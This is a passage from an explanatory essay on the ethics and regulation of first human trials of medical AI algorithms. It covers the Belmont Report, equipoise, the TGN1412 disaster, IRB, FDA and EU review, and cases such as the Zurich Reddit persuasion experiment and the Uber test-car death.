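Patients in a silent trial run almost no risk from the algorithm, because nobody acts on its output. But once a doctor may give the dose that a program recommends, the patients are taking part in research that could hurt them, and medicine has long-standing conditions for such research. The people who wrote those conditions were thinking mainly of drugs and surgery, so applying them to software takes some work.

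### Six conditions

The main American statement is HHS's *The Belmont Report*. A national commission wrote it in 1979, against a background of abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers kept poor black men from effective treatment for syphilis. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) now publishes it. Its international counterpart is the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in October 2024. Together with later work on first-in-human trials, these documents support an argument with six premises:

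1. The question is worth answering, and the trial can answer it.
2. No study that puts people at less risk could answer it.
3. The investigators have removed every risk that the question does not require.
4. The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits for participants and the knowledge gained.
5. The investigators choose participants fairly.
6. Participants, or people entitled to decide for them, consent freely and know what the trial involves.

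If all six conditions hold, the trial may begin, subject to the law and an ethics board's approval. Doing well on one condition can't make up for failing another. For example, willing volunteers don't justify a trial whose question a simulator could have answered.

The second premise is the ethical reason for synthetic tests. The commission wanted investigators to establish whether they need human subjects at all, and for a learning algorithm the answer depends on the question. A silent trial can show whether an insulin policy copes with late glucose readings, though not what the policy's doses do to glucose. A team that exposes patients to find out how the policy handles late readings therefore violates that requirement. Each earlier test reduces the number of questions that investigators may properly use a first trial to answer.

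On the third and fourth premises, the Declaration requires researchers to be confident that they have assessed the risks adequately and can manage them. The Belmont Report gives special weight to risks and benefits for participants, but accepts that the interests of others can sometimes justify a risk. Although it expects numerical methods to be available only rarely, it calls for investigators to explain how they estimated the risks and for reviewers to check those estimates against known facts and other studies.

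The commission objected to recruiting people merely because they are easy to find or manipulate. Fair selection is difficult for a learned policy because the safest first participants are usually the people most like those in its training data, as in the RL-DITR trial. Choosing them is defensible for a first trial, but it becomes unfair if developers then sell the algorithm to everyone without testing it on other groups.

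The commission suggested a "reasonable volunteer" standard for consent, meaning someone who knows that the procedure is not necessary for their care and perhaps not fully understood. Such a person would presumably want to know that no patient has received a dose from the policy and that its good results came from simulated patients.

### Uncertainty among experts

Doctors owe each patient the best treatment they know of, so they need a justification for assigning treatments at random. The usual one is equipoise. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, distinguished two versions of it. Theoretical equipoise exists when the evidence for two treatments is exactly balanced. A hunch or the first pair of results can upset that balance, so if trials required it, hardly any could start, let alone finish. Clinical equipoise exists when the expert community has no consensus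 about which treatment is better. A doctor who strongly prefers one treatment may still take part in the trial, provided the doctor accepts that competent colleagues disagree.

Freedman held that an ethical trial must start from clinical equipoise and be designed so that a successful result could be expected to end that equipoise. The comparison of an insulin system with senior physicians in 149 inpatients fits both conditions well. Doctors could reasonably disagree about which would do better, and the result was strong enough to change some of their minds.

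The first exposure doesn't meet the standard of clinical equipoise. Before any patient has received a dose from a policy, experts mostly agree that the policy should not replace a doctor, so there is no dispute about treatment to settle. A trial of 16 patients without a comparison group couldn't settle one anyway. If ethics boards demanded clinical equipoise at this stage, no new treatment could reach its first patient. Freedman noted that investigators often need uncontrolled trials in people to work out dosage and administration before a controlled trial can begin.

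Kimmelman (2012), in *A theoretical framework for early human studies*, distinguishes risk from ignorance. Late in development, investigators know roughly which harms to expect and can estimate how likely they are. Early on, they may not know which harms are possible, how likely the expected ones are, or which details of use matter. Early trials are meant to turn that ignorance into risk that a larger trial can measure.

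Kimmelman (2026), in *New oncology trial designs and equipoise*, bases early trials on experts' uncertainty about whether a treatment deserves further development. In a hypothetical cancer trial, investigators first compare two doses for safety and early signs of effect, when almost nobody thinks the drug is ready for use in care. If one dose does well enough, some experts come to believe that it is better than existing treatment, while others doubt it. Clinical equipoise then exists for the first time, and the investigators ask participants to consent again because the trial now offers them something different.

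So hope of a cure cannot justify the risks of a first trial. Researchers have to find the limits of a useful dose in early drug trials, so Kimmelman expects some participants to receive too little and others too much. About 0.5 percent of participants in early cancer trials die from the drug. Algorithm developers can find many of their policy's limits with simulators and recorded data, so they should need fewer patients to find the rest. Participants should still hear that the trial is mainly for the benefit of later patients.

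Some ethicists reject equipoise. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* (2026) summarises the criticism made by Franklin Miller and Howard Brody, who argue that investigators do not owe participants what doctors owe patients in ordinary care. This dispute matters a great deal for comparative trials but much less for first exposures, where both sides have to rely on the value of the knowledge and on limits to the risk.

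### The TGN1412 trial

In 2006 an antibody called TGN1412 passed its animal tests and then nearly killed the first six people who received it. It activates T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to a receptor called CD28, without the second signal that T cells normally need. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to use it against autoimmune diseases and a cancer of the immune system.

*TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reviews the animal data. TeGenero chose rhesus and cynomolgus monkeys because the antibody binds to their CD28 about as strongly as to the human version. Weekly doses of 50 mg per kilogram of body weight for four weeks caused the monkeys no visible harm, but moderately raised some of their cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use as signals. The first volunteers received 0.1 mg/kg, a dose 500 times smaller.

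On 13 March 2006, at a private trial unit in a London hospital, six healthy men received an anti-CD28 monoclonal antibody and two received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the men afterwards, reported the case in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Staff had started the infusions ten minutes apart, so the eighth began about 70 minutes after the first. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after each man's dose, followed by fever and falling blood pressure. The drug had triggered a massive release of cytokines. Within 16 hours, all six men given the drug were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All survived, one of them after 21 days in intensive care.

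If the volunteers had been dosed two hours apart, the first man to receive the drug would have been visibly ill before the next infusion. Because the infusions were closer together, six people had a bad reaction instead of one.

A government-appointed expert group led by Gordon Duff concluded that the drug had worked as designed, according to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*. Human immune systems responded far more strongly than the monkeys' had. Later research found a likely reason. *Immune‐related adverse events of antibody‐based biological medicines in cancer therapy* (2024) reports that a group of human T cells with immune memory carries a lot of CD28, while the same cells in the monkeys do not. *Living in LALA land* (2024) adds that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which binds to different receptors.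 The monkeys were whole living animals, unlike a simulator, but they still lacked the process behind the human response.

A safer test could have revealed the danger. In *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*, Stebbings and colleagues (2007) fixed the antibody to a surface and then added human white blood cells, which released large amounts of cytokines. The developer's own tests on human cells had not warned of this reaction. Stebbings and colleagues had the benefit of hindsight, since they knew which reaction they were trying to reproduce. But their result shows that the second condition depends on how hard investigators look for alternatives.

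The starting dose was also less cautious than it looked. The share of receptors that a drug occupies is roughly

$$\frac{C}{C + K_d}$$

where $C$ is its concentration and $K_d$ is the concentration that fills half of them. A man of 70 kg received 7 mg, which in 2.5 litres of blood plasma comes to about 19 nanomoles per litre. For TGN1412, $K_d$ is about 1.9, so the first dose could have filled about 91 percent of the receptors. Filling 10 percent would have taken roughly a ninetieth of that dose.

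Duff's group recommended that trials of this type give the first dose to one person and allow enough time for reactions to appear before dosing anyone else (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, 2006). Its final report made 22 recommendations (Day, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*, 2006). The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007 and revised it in 2017. The guideline covers staggered dosing and a different way of choosing the first dose. In addition to calculating a fraction of the highest dose that seemed safe in animals, developers use data on human cells and receptors to estimate the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people. For a high-risk drug, they start from the lower of the two doses.

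### Judging the evidence behind a first trial

A review board sees only a summary of the preclinical work, and the summary is nearly always encouraging because developers drop the treatments that fail. Kimmelman and London (2011), in *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials*, suggest examining how the tests were done and how similar treatments fared.

Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the result. In one analysis, only 12 percent of animal studies assigned animals at random, and only 14 percent hid the assignment from whoever judged the outcome. Construct validity concerns whether the test represented the planned use. Developers of a failed stroke drug had tested it in rodents with normal blood pressure, which may have made the drug look promising. External validity concerns whether the result holds when conditions change. Asking the same questions about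 synthetic tests exposes weaknesses in them too.

| Validity | Question for a synthetic test | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Did the policy cause the good result? | The estimated gain of a stroke policy mostly disappeared after correction for how severe the strokes were |
| Construct | Did the test represent the planned use? | Four-hour time bins reversed the order of glucose readings and insulin changes |
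| External | Does the result survive new conditions? | Seven insulin algorithms met their safety targets on training patients, and none did on new ones |

Kimmelman and London use the term "evidential conservatism" for looking only at studies of the treatment itself. Their example is semagacestat, an Alzheimer's drug designed to reduce the protein amyloid-β. Eight other drugs with the same target had failed in randomised trials or proved too toxic. Those results should have lowered expectations for semagacestat, however good the laboratory results were. In the semagacestat trial, patients on the drug developed dementia earlier than those on placebo and had more skin cancer.

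About 5 percent of cancer products that enter trials eventually get a licence. Suppose that 5 of 100 candidate treatments work, and that a preclinical test passes 90 percent of those that work and 50 percent of those that don't. Then 4.5 working treatments and 47.5 ineffective ones pass, so a treatment that passes has about a 9 percent chance of working. That chance would be higher with a better test or in a field where more candidates work.

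Learning algorithms have a short record in human trials. Frost and colleagues' review included three policies that had reached a prospective human trial, and none of them treated sepsis, so the developer of a new sepsis policy has no earlier successes to cite. The choice of comparison group is also open to argument, as Kimmelman and London admit, since the same drug can be grouped with stroke drugs or with drugs whose names begin with "n". An insulin policy might belong with conventional insulin controllers, which have done fairly well in people, or with policies learned from patient records, which have hardly been tested in people. How the policy was trained seems more relevant, because it determines the likely errors.

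Lavery (2011), in *How Can Institutional Review Boards Best Interpret Preclinical Data?*, welcomes the proposal but doubts that it would have protected the TGN1412 volunteers. A board could have asked whether monkeys were similar enough to humans, but it could not have learned from the monkey data which difference to look for. Any review of evidence has this limit, so protection against harms that nobody can name in advance has to come from the trial itself, by starting small and waiting between participants. In a passage quoted in *Designing Preclinical Studies in Germline Gene Editing* (2019), Kimmelman also advises keeping the "translational distance" between the last tests and the first trial modest, so that fewer differences can matter.

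### Where software differs from a drug

An algorithm is easier to stop and to check than a drug. The team can switch it off within seconds, while the London doctors could not take TGN1412 out of anyone's blood. A person can also read a recommended dose before giving it, but nobody can inspect what a drug will do before it acts.

Both advantages are smaller than they look. Switching off a program ends its decisions but not their effects. Injected insulin keeps acting for hours, and a patient whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured may stay at home for days. The hepatitis drug fialuridine caused severe delayed harm. According to Attarwala, shorter pilot treatment at first appeared not to have damaged patients' livers. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient's liver failed, and the investigators stopped the drug for everyone. Seven more patients developed severe liver damage anyway,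 and five people died. An algorithm that slowly gets patients or staff into bad habits could likewise do harm that appears late and continues after the team turns it off.

Inspection helps only if the inspector can recognise a bad output. The health workers in Kano accepted harmful suggestions nearly as often as helpful ones. A doctor checking insulin doses probably does better, since a dose is a single number in a familiar range.

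In other respects software is harder to test than a drug, because it can change during a trial and its effect depends on its users. A faulty update can reach every patient at once, so ten patients on the same program do not provide ten independent chances to notice a problem before it spreads.

### Testing the algorithm together with its users

A drug helps only at the right dose and in the right patients, often with other treatments or monitoring. Kimmelman's name for the whole package is an "intervention ensemble". McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, apply the idea to medical algorithms. They argue that a trial should test the program together with the practices around it, and that developers should specify six elements:

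- the use case, meaning whom the program should help and how
- its task, and how its output enters into decisions
- the performance that counts as success, compared with the alternatives
- its performance in different groups of patients
- the conditions in which it works, and those in which it is likely to fail
- a plan for monitoring it in use

The main example is IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its developers tested it at ten primary care sites, with a standard camera and staff who had four hours of training. They had set minimums of 75 percent for sensitivity and 77.5 percent for specificity, and the program reached 87 and 90 percent. About 24 percent of the patients had the disease, and 73 percent of positive results were correct. At a clinic where only 8 percent had it, about 43 percent of positive results would be correct, and eye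 specialists would see many more healthy people. The trial did not measure whether patients reached a specialist sooner or kept more of their sight.

For RL-DITR, the tested ensemble included standard hospital meals, patients without acute complications and a physician who confirmed doses twice a day. A hospital that dropped the physician's check would be using a different intervention, even if it ran the same program. Under this framework, the claim that an algorithm has already been tested in people applies only to the ensemble in which it was tested.

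It also makes evidence go out of date quickly. If each of the six elements had only three plausible versions, there would be 729 combinations, too many for any developer to test. Kimmelman faces the same problem with drugs and aims only to find at least one combination that deserves a large trial and to learn some of its limits. That seems right for algorithms as well. McCradden and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether using their framework improves results. They don't require the program to be explainable, since doctors also use drugs whose mechanism nobody knows if good trials have shown a benefit.

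### What a starting dose could mean

Drug developers begin with a small dose, but there is no agreed equivalent for a learning algorithm. A trial team can limit at least four things, shown here for an insulin policy.

| Limit | Small start | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Background insulin overnight | Doses at meals |
| Autonomy | A doctor approves every dose | A doctor reviews only unusual doses |
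| Number of people | One patient | Ten patients at once |
| Size of permitted action | Within 1 unit of the doctor's dose | Within 4 units |

These limits protect people in different ways. Suppose $n$ patients each receive $k$ doses, a share $p$ of the recommended doses are dangerous, and the doctor stops a share $c$ of the dangerous ones. The expected number that reach patients is

$$n \cdot k \cdot p \cdot (1 - c)$$

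If 10 patients are each due 14 doses, 1 percent of the recommended doses are dangerous, and a doctor stops 80 percent of those, the expected number of dangerous doses given is 0.28. If the doctor stops only 20 percent, it rises to 1.12. Starting with one patient instead of ten cuts the expected total to a tenth but leaves that patient's own risk unchanged. The fourth condition protects each participant, so a small trial does not justify permitting large doses.

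The European change in choosing drug doses suggests how to set the size of the permitted action. A team could take the range of doses that was safe in simulation and allow a fraction of it. TeGenero's choice was similar, and it fails if the simulator is wrong in the relevant way. The alternative is to ask how bad a dose the patient could tolerate. Suppose the doctor's dose would bring glucose to 150 mg/dL, and each extra unit of insulin lowers it by 40. Then

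$$\frac{150 - 70}{40} = 2$$

so the policy could add up to 2 units without taking glucose below 70, however poor its judgement. This limit depends on the patient's response to insulin and not on the policy's simulated record. It covers one dose only, because several extra doses in a row would add up. It can also do harm if the patient suddenly needs much more insulin, so a doctor must be able to exceed it.

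The wait between participants should be at least as long as the harm takes to appear. That might be seconds for a stumble on a prosthetic leg, a day for an insulin dose, and weeks for a change in how patients describe their symptoms. Staggering participants is expensive when harms appear slowly, and teams may have to accept that a short first trial cannot detect those harms.

### The cost of waiting

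Caution can also harm patients, though no one can identify which ones. The Belmont Report counts the loss of benefits from research among the harms to consider, and notes that research can show accepted practices to be dangerous. Suppose a sepsis policy has a 10 percent chance of working and would save 400 lives a year if it did. A six-month delay would then result in an expected 20 additional deaths. Some evidence can come only from patients, not from simulators or archives, so a board that requires near certainty before a first trial will never approve one.

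The same calculation doesn't justify skipping a test whose result could change the plan. A test on human cells would have delayed the TGN1412 trial only briefly, while the injuries halted it altogether. Kimmelman and London expect their approach to produce more pessimistic forecasts. In reply to the worry that this would slow progress, they say developers can test a doubtful assumption first, change the trial to lower its risks, or go ahead and tell volunteers plainly that the trial's purpose is to gain knowledge.

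Often, though, the alternative to a trial is a rollout without one, as with the first Epic sepsis model. Public attitudes may encourage such rollouts. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People often considered it acceptable to impose either of two untested policies on everyone, but objected to a randomised experiment to find out which was better.

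Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied in *The minimum mean paradox* (2019) that such averages can appear even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose half of the participants rate policy A at 5 and policy B at 3, and the other half do the reverse. If everyone rates the experiment the same as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 3, while each policy averages 4. Heck and colleagues (2020) had each participant rate both policies and the experiment, and some still rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. Some aversion to experiments therefore seems real, though the original averages could have exaggerated it.

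The finding applies most directly to comparisons between options that people already accept, such as two hospital scheduling programs. An insulin policy that has never been used on a patient is not yet an acceptable option. A patient who objects to a trial of it may simply be worried about the policy, and would have even more reason to object if the hospital used it on everyone without a trial.

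## What ethics boards review and what they miss

The conditions for a first trial protect patients only if someone checks them before the trial starts. In the United States, an ethics board checks them for some projects, but others reach people without board review. Suppose a university hospital wants to build an insulin adviser like RL-DITR. Its team will train a policy on old records, run it on the wards without showing doctors its doses, and then start showing them. Two sets of federal rules determine who reviews each step and how closely.

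### The Common Rule

The Common Rule is the federal policy for protecting human subjects in research that the government funds or conducts. Many universities also apply it to their other studies. When federal agencies revised the rule, they decided not to extend it to clinical trials without federal funding (*Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, Federal Register, 2017). The *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), from the MRCT Center, a clinical trials centre at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, takes ethics boards through the rule's tests in order.

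A board begins by deciding whether the project is research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A hospital that only wants to improve its own dosing can often call the work quality improvement, which generally needs no review. But SACHRP, the committee that advised the US health department on research ethics, was stricter about learning algorithms. Its *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) accepts that building an algorithm for use only on its original data might not be research. Building one for data that nobody has collected yet is, in the committee's opinion, like developing a diagnostic test and deserves the same oversight. By that standard, developing the insulin adviser is research even if no other hospital ever uses it.

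Next, the board asks whether the project involves human subjects. A subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. If the hospital removes identifying details so that the team can't readily tell whose records they are, the patients are not subjects. If the team asks doctors to rate the policy's doses, however, those doctors are subjects, because the team interacts with them to learn how they judge the doses.

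The Common Rule exempts some research with human subjects. For existing records, one exemption applies if the information is publicly available or if the team records it without identifying the subjects. Another applies if HIPAA, the health privacy law, already governs the information's use. A project on identifiable hospital charts can therefore be exempt, but the team still needs the patients' authorisation or a waiver under HIPAA.

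If no exemption applies, the board asks whether the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations. One experienced member can approve many minimal-risk studies through expedited review, while the full board reviews riskier ones. SACHRP expected most AI research on records to count as minimal risk and qualify for a waiver of consent.

For the insulin adviser, the answers change as the project moves towards patients.

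| | Model building on records | Silent trial | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human subjects? | No, if the records are de-identified | Usually, since the team links doses to patients' later results | Yes |
| More than minimal risk? | Usually not | Usually not | Almost certainly |
| Likely review | None, exempt or expedited | Often expedited | Full board |
| Device rules | Rarely relevant | The board checks whether the program is a device | The sponsor and board judge how risky it is |

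### Who judges the risk of a device

The FDA's rules for medical devices apply regardless of who pays for the study. US law excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions, but only if it meets four criteria, which the MRCT Center lists for boards. The software must not process medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support a professional's decisions, and let the professional check the basis of each recommendation instead of mainly relying on it. The last criterion would be hard for the insulin adviser to meet, because a doctor can see the patient's glucose readings and the recommended dose but not why a neural network chose 14 units instead of 9.

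If the adviser is a device, the next decision is whether the study poses a significant risk. Under FDA rules, significant-risk studies include those of devices that are important for treating disease and could seriously harm a participant. The sponsor, here the hospital, makes the first judgement and explains it to the board. If the board agrees that the risk is not significant, the trial can start with the board's approval and no application to the FDA. If the board disagrees, the sponsor must apply to the FDA for an investigational device exemption, and can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The FDA can overrule both the sponsor and the board, but it may never learn of a study they classed as not posing a significant risk.

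A hospital would probably argue that its adviser poses no significant risk because a doctor approves every dose. That approval is relevant because the board must judge the device as the study will use it. But the argument assumes that the doctor will catch bad doses, which the Kano study of health workers gives reason to doubt. The team could test this assumption by adding dangerous doses to old cases and counting how many the doctors reject. Without such evidence, the board should treat the risk as significant, because too much insulin can cause a seizure.

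### What boards should ask for at each stage

SACHRP's 2022 recommendations dealt mainly with data. The committee wanted the health department (HHS) to re-examine what makes data identifiable, because combining datasets can reveal who someone is. It also asked whether researchers who infer sensitive facts about unnamed people were creating "virtual subjects" whom they could study without following the rules. The recommendations did not bind any board. HHS terminated the committee in March 2025. The office that oversees ethics boards shrank to about 10 staff that spring, according to Public Citizen, which puts full staffing at about 40.

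People who run reviews have offered more practical guidance. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) divides a project into three stages according to how close its output comes to affecting people. Before the first stage, researchers write down what the program should do, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions nobody may base on its output. For the insulin adviser, this statement might limit use to adults with type 2 diabetes on general wards who eat regular meals, exclude intensive care and pregnancy, and require a doctor's approval for every dose.

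The MRCT Center uses a similar division, and the University of Washington based its guidance largely on the two schemes. Since August 2025, that guidance has covered AI research that is led by the university's medical school and enrols its patients or uses its medical data.

| Stage | MRCT Center | Eto and colleagues | University of Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Source of the data, terms of collection, risk of re-identification | Data that represent the intended patients, and no claims of practical usefulness | Usually expedited review; no results released for patient care |
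| Validation | Intended use, error rates, plans for dealing with bias | Accuracy by group, usability, tests with ambiguous inputs, a decision on device status | Usually expedited review, generally with advice from AI experts |
| Use in care | Who checks the output and how promptly, and how the team monitors performance | A way to override the program, preset limits for stopping, a plan for switching it off | Full board more often, generally with advice from AI experts |

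Washington's board reviews only one stage at a time, so approval to train the insulin policy would not allow the team to show its doses to doctors. The team would have to submit a new application or a modification with the results so far. The university has also reinterpreted the definition of a human subject to bring some research on de-identified data under review. Other universities could do the same without waiting for federal rules to change.

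The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* describes a different approach without separate stages. Since May 2026, the university's application form has asked how a study uses AI. The protocol should explain how the team will validate the output for the people in the study, watch for declining performance and handle errors. It should also state whether the program is fixed or adaptive. The board must approve any change in the use of AI before the team makes it. The team should tell participants whether the program is experimental and whether its output could influence decisions about them.

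Silent trials only partly fit Eto and colleagues' scheme. Its second stage bars any influence on care, which suits a silent trial, but they also describe clinical testing at that stage as separate from live patient data and electronic records. A silent trial needs live data to reveal late readings or a change of file format. Washington's rule, which forbids any effect on care, fits silent trials better.

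A more serious weakness is that a program would first be used in patients' care at a stage meant for large confirmatory trials. The MRCT Center describes its last stage as the use of a "tested and validated" system and compares it to phase 3 of drug development. Eto and colleagues do say that this stage often starts with small studies, but the list of documents for entering it sets no minimum accuracy or minimum number of silent cases. The MRCT Center tells boards to ask whether validation has been "adequate" and leaves them to decide what that means, so two boards could follow the same guidance and reach opposite decisions about the insulin adviser.

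### How boards actually decide

Hardly any data show whether the new guidance leads to better decisions. Eto and colleagues report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted their scheme, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls three-stage review an emerging gold standard. In *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool v2.0*, Eto reports a 21 percent improvement in reviewers' confidence with a companion tool that lists risks by stage, but confident reviewers can still approve a bad study. Eto and colleagues criticize a pilot in the Veterans Affairs health system on similar grounds. The pilot added AI questions to the board's form and recorded how easy reviewers found their task, but not whether the questions changed any decisions or protected participants better.

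Older evidence suggests that ethics boards' decisions vary a lot. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues reported submitting one observational study to the boards of 43 Veterans Affairs clinics. One board exempted it, 10 gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board and one rejected it as too dangerous. Since 2020, most federally funded studies at several US sites have had to use a single board, which removes disagreement between boards over the same study, but different boards can still treat similar projects differently.

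A better test would be to send many boards the same fictional plan with known faults. For example, a plan for testing an insulin adviser could group the data into four-hour bins, or report good results only on the simulator used for training. Comparing the share of boards that noticed each fault with and without a given framework would show whether the framework helps.

### The European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, governs clinical investigations of medical devices by both commercial and academic sponsors. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An insulin adviser would be class IIb or III. For a class III device, the sponsor needs the national authority's authorisation as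 well as a favourable ethics review. For non-invasive devices below class III, the investigation can usually start once the authority has validated the application, unless an ethics committee objects or national law is stricter. The authority therefore receives an application even for these devices, whereas in the United States a hospital and its board can agree on a low-risk classification without involving the regulator.

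The EU's AI Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk uses such as hiring or grading students, a developer must submit a test plan to the national market surveillance authority and register the test. People in the test must normally give informed consent, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the program's decisions. A test can last up to six months and be extended once for six more. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved unless national law requires explicit approval.

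Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most provisions, including those on real-world testing, apply from 2 August 2026, and the requirements on AI in medical devices apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the medical device requirements, to August 2028 at the latest. The postponement would make little difference to a first trial of an insulin adviser, because the device regulation already governs clinical investigations.

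European guidance leaves boards with some of the same difficulties as American guidance. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (techinhsr newsletter, 2026) points out that new European guidelines on generative AI in research address researchers, institutions and funders, but not ethics committees. Draft data-protection guidelines from April 2026 treat ethical standards, including committee review, as one sign that a project is genuine scientific research. Neither set of guidelines explains how a committee should evaluate an algorithm.

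### What escapes review

Studies that use de-identified records avoid ethics review most easily. The US Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) concluded that much AI research complies with the rules without adequately protecting the people whose data it uses. Patients have to let a hospital record their information to receive care, so they have little choice about supplying it. If someone later identifies a patient by combining the records with other data, the harm falls on a person the rules never counted as a research subject. Reviewing every such project would be expensive, and the risk to any one patient is usually small. The case for review is strongest when the records are detailed or will leave the hospital.

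Boards also have to disregard some harms. Under the Common Rule's approval criteria, published by eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, they should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". They do have to consider the importance of that knowledge, so they count society's possible gains but not its possible losses. Suppose the insulin adviser works worse for an ethnic group that is rare in the training records. The board can consider the danger to members of that group in the trial, but most boards would disregard the danger to those who use the program after its release. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady note in *Institutional Review Board Approval* that boards may interpret the clause differently.

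The clause on long-range effects makes more sense for a drug that is ten years from the market than for a learning algorithm. According to WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), AI research can lead to a commercial product in as little as 12 months. A board might therefore set aside an effect as "long-range" even though patients will feel it the following year.

Technical expertise is another gap. The Common Rule requires at least five members of varied backgrounds, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, but it doesn't require anyone who understands machine learning. Boards can invite experts, as Washington generally does for the later stages. WHO warns that boards may lack the necessary training and capacity, and that having them review all AI research could overwhelm them. Boards may also have to review a proposal before even the researchers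 understand its risks. Reviewing one stage at a time helps, because the board sees the insulin policy's results from the silent stage before it decides on live use.

Most product tests by companies never reach an ethics board. If a test has no federal funding and doesn't involve a product that the FDA regulates, US law generally doesn't require ethics review. A company can give half of its users one version of a general chatbot and half another, and measure which keeps them talking longer. Many such tests are harmless, but the exemption depends on the funding and the type of product, not on the risk to users.

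### People who never enrolled

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The users did not know they were arguing with a language model or taking part in an experiment. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first inferred the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

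An ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum's rules already banned undisclosed AI comments. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also switched from general arguments to personalised ones without going back to the committee. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish its results.

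The researchers defended the study as socially important and said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. People who know they are arguing with a program may respond differently. But OpenAI had already measured its models' persuasiveness using saved posts from the same forum and paid raters who judged the arguments, without contacting the forum's users. That method could have answered at least part of the question at much lower risk, and a binding review could have required the researchers to try it first.

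The second case involved no ethics board. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The program kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it failed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

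Uber relied on a safety operator to correct such errors, but the operator was looking at a phone. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while the program drove. The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. A doctor who confirms hundreds of sensible insulin doses could become inattentive in the same way.

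Uber's program was not a medical device, and no federal research rule required an ethics board to review the test. Even under such a rule, Herzberg would have been a bystander, not an enrolled participant. Medical algorithms can also harm bystanders. If an insulin-dosing algorithm causes low blood sugar in a patient who is driving, the patient can crash and injure other people, and frequent false alarms on a ward take nurses away from patients outside the trial.

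### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to review effects on society separately. At Stanford, researchers seeking funding from certain AI programmes must first describe their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that the review panel had assessed 41 proposals, and that 58 percent of the researchers surveyed felt the process had influenced their design. Eto and colleagues object that this review happens before funding, does not replace the protection of individual participants, and could cause delays at institutions with fewer resources. The review also depends on controlling the funding, so it would not have stopped Uber. SACHRP preferred federal action on harms that extend beyond one institution, because local solutions would protect some groups better than others.

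Public registration before an algorithm is first tried on people would be cheaper. US law already requires many device trials to register, but it exempts small feasibility studies, and first trials are often of this kind. Registering those too would let a board see how similar algorithms had fared, including those whose developers gave up. Companies can object that registration would reveal their plans to competitors, though a registry could keep technical details confidential for a time. Registration doesn't guarantee that results will be reported, as the AI Clinician's bedside study shows.

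Protecting bystanders is more contentious. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) acknowledges that research can put bystanders and whole communities at significant risk. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials* finds that some guidelines hardly mention bystanders while others protect them more than participants. By contrast, *Bystanders and ethical review of research* (2020) argues that prior review exists because the aims of science have led researchers to abuse their subjects, a reason that doesn't apply to bystanders. It also warns that because the number of possible bystanders has no limit, reviewing every risk to them could deter useful research.

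Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, distinguishes research subjects from bystanders. Researchers use their subjects as a means to knowledge, so they normally need consent before exposing them to substantial risk. They may also endanger bystanders, but they don't use them. On this view, the Reddit users had a stronger claim to be asked than Herzberg did, since the experiment consisted of trying to change their minds. Uber did not need Herzberg to test its car, and could hardly have asked everyone who might cross the road.

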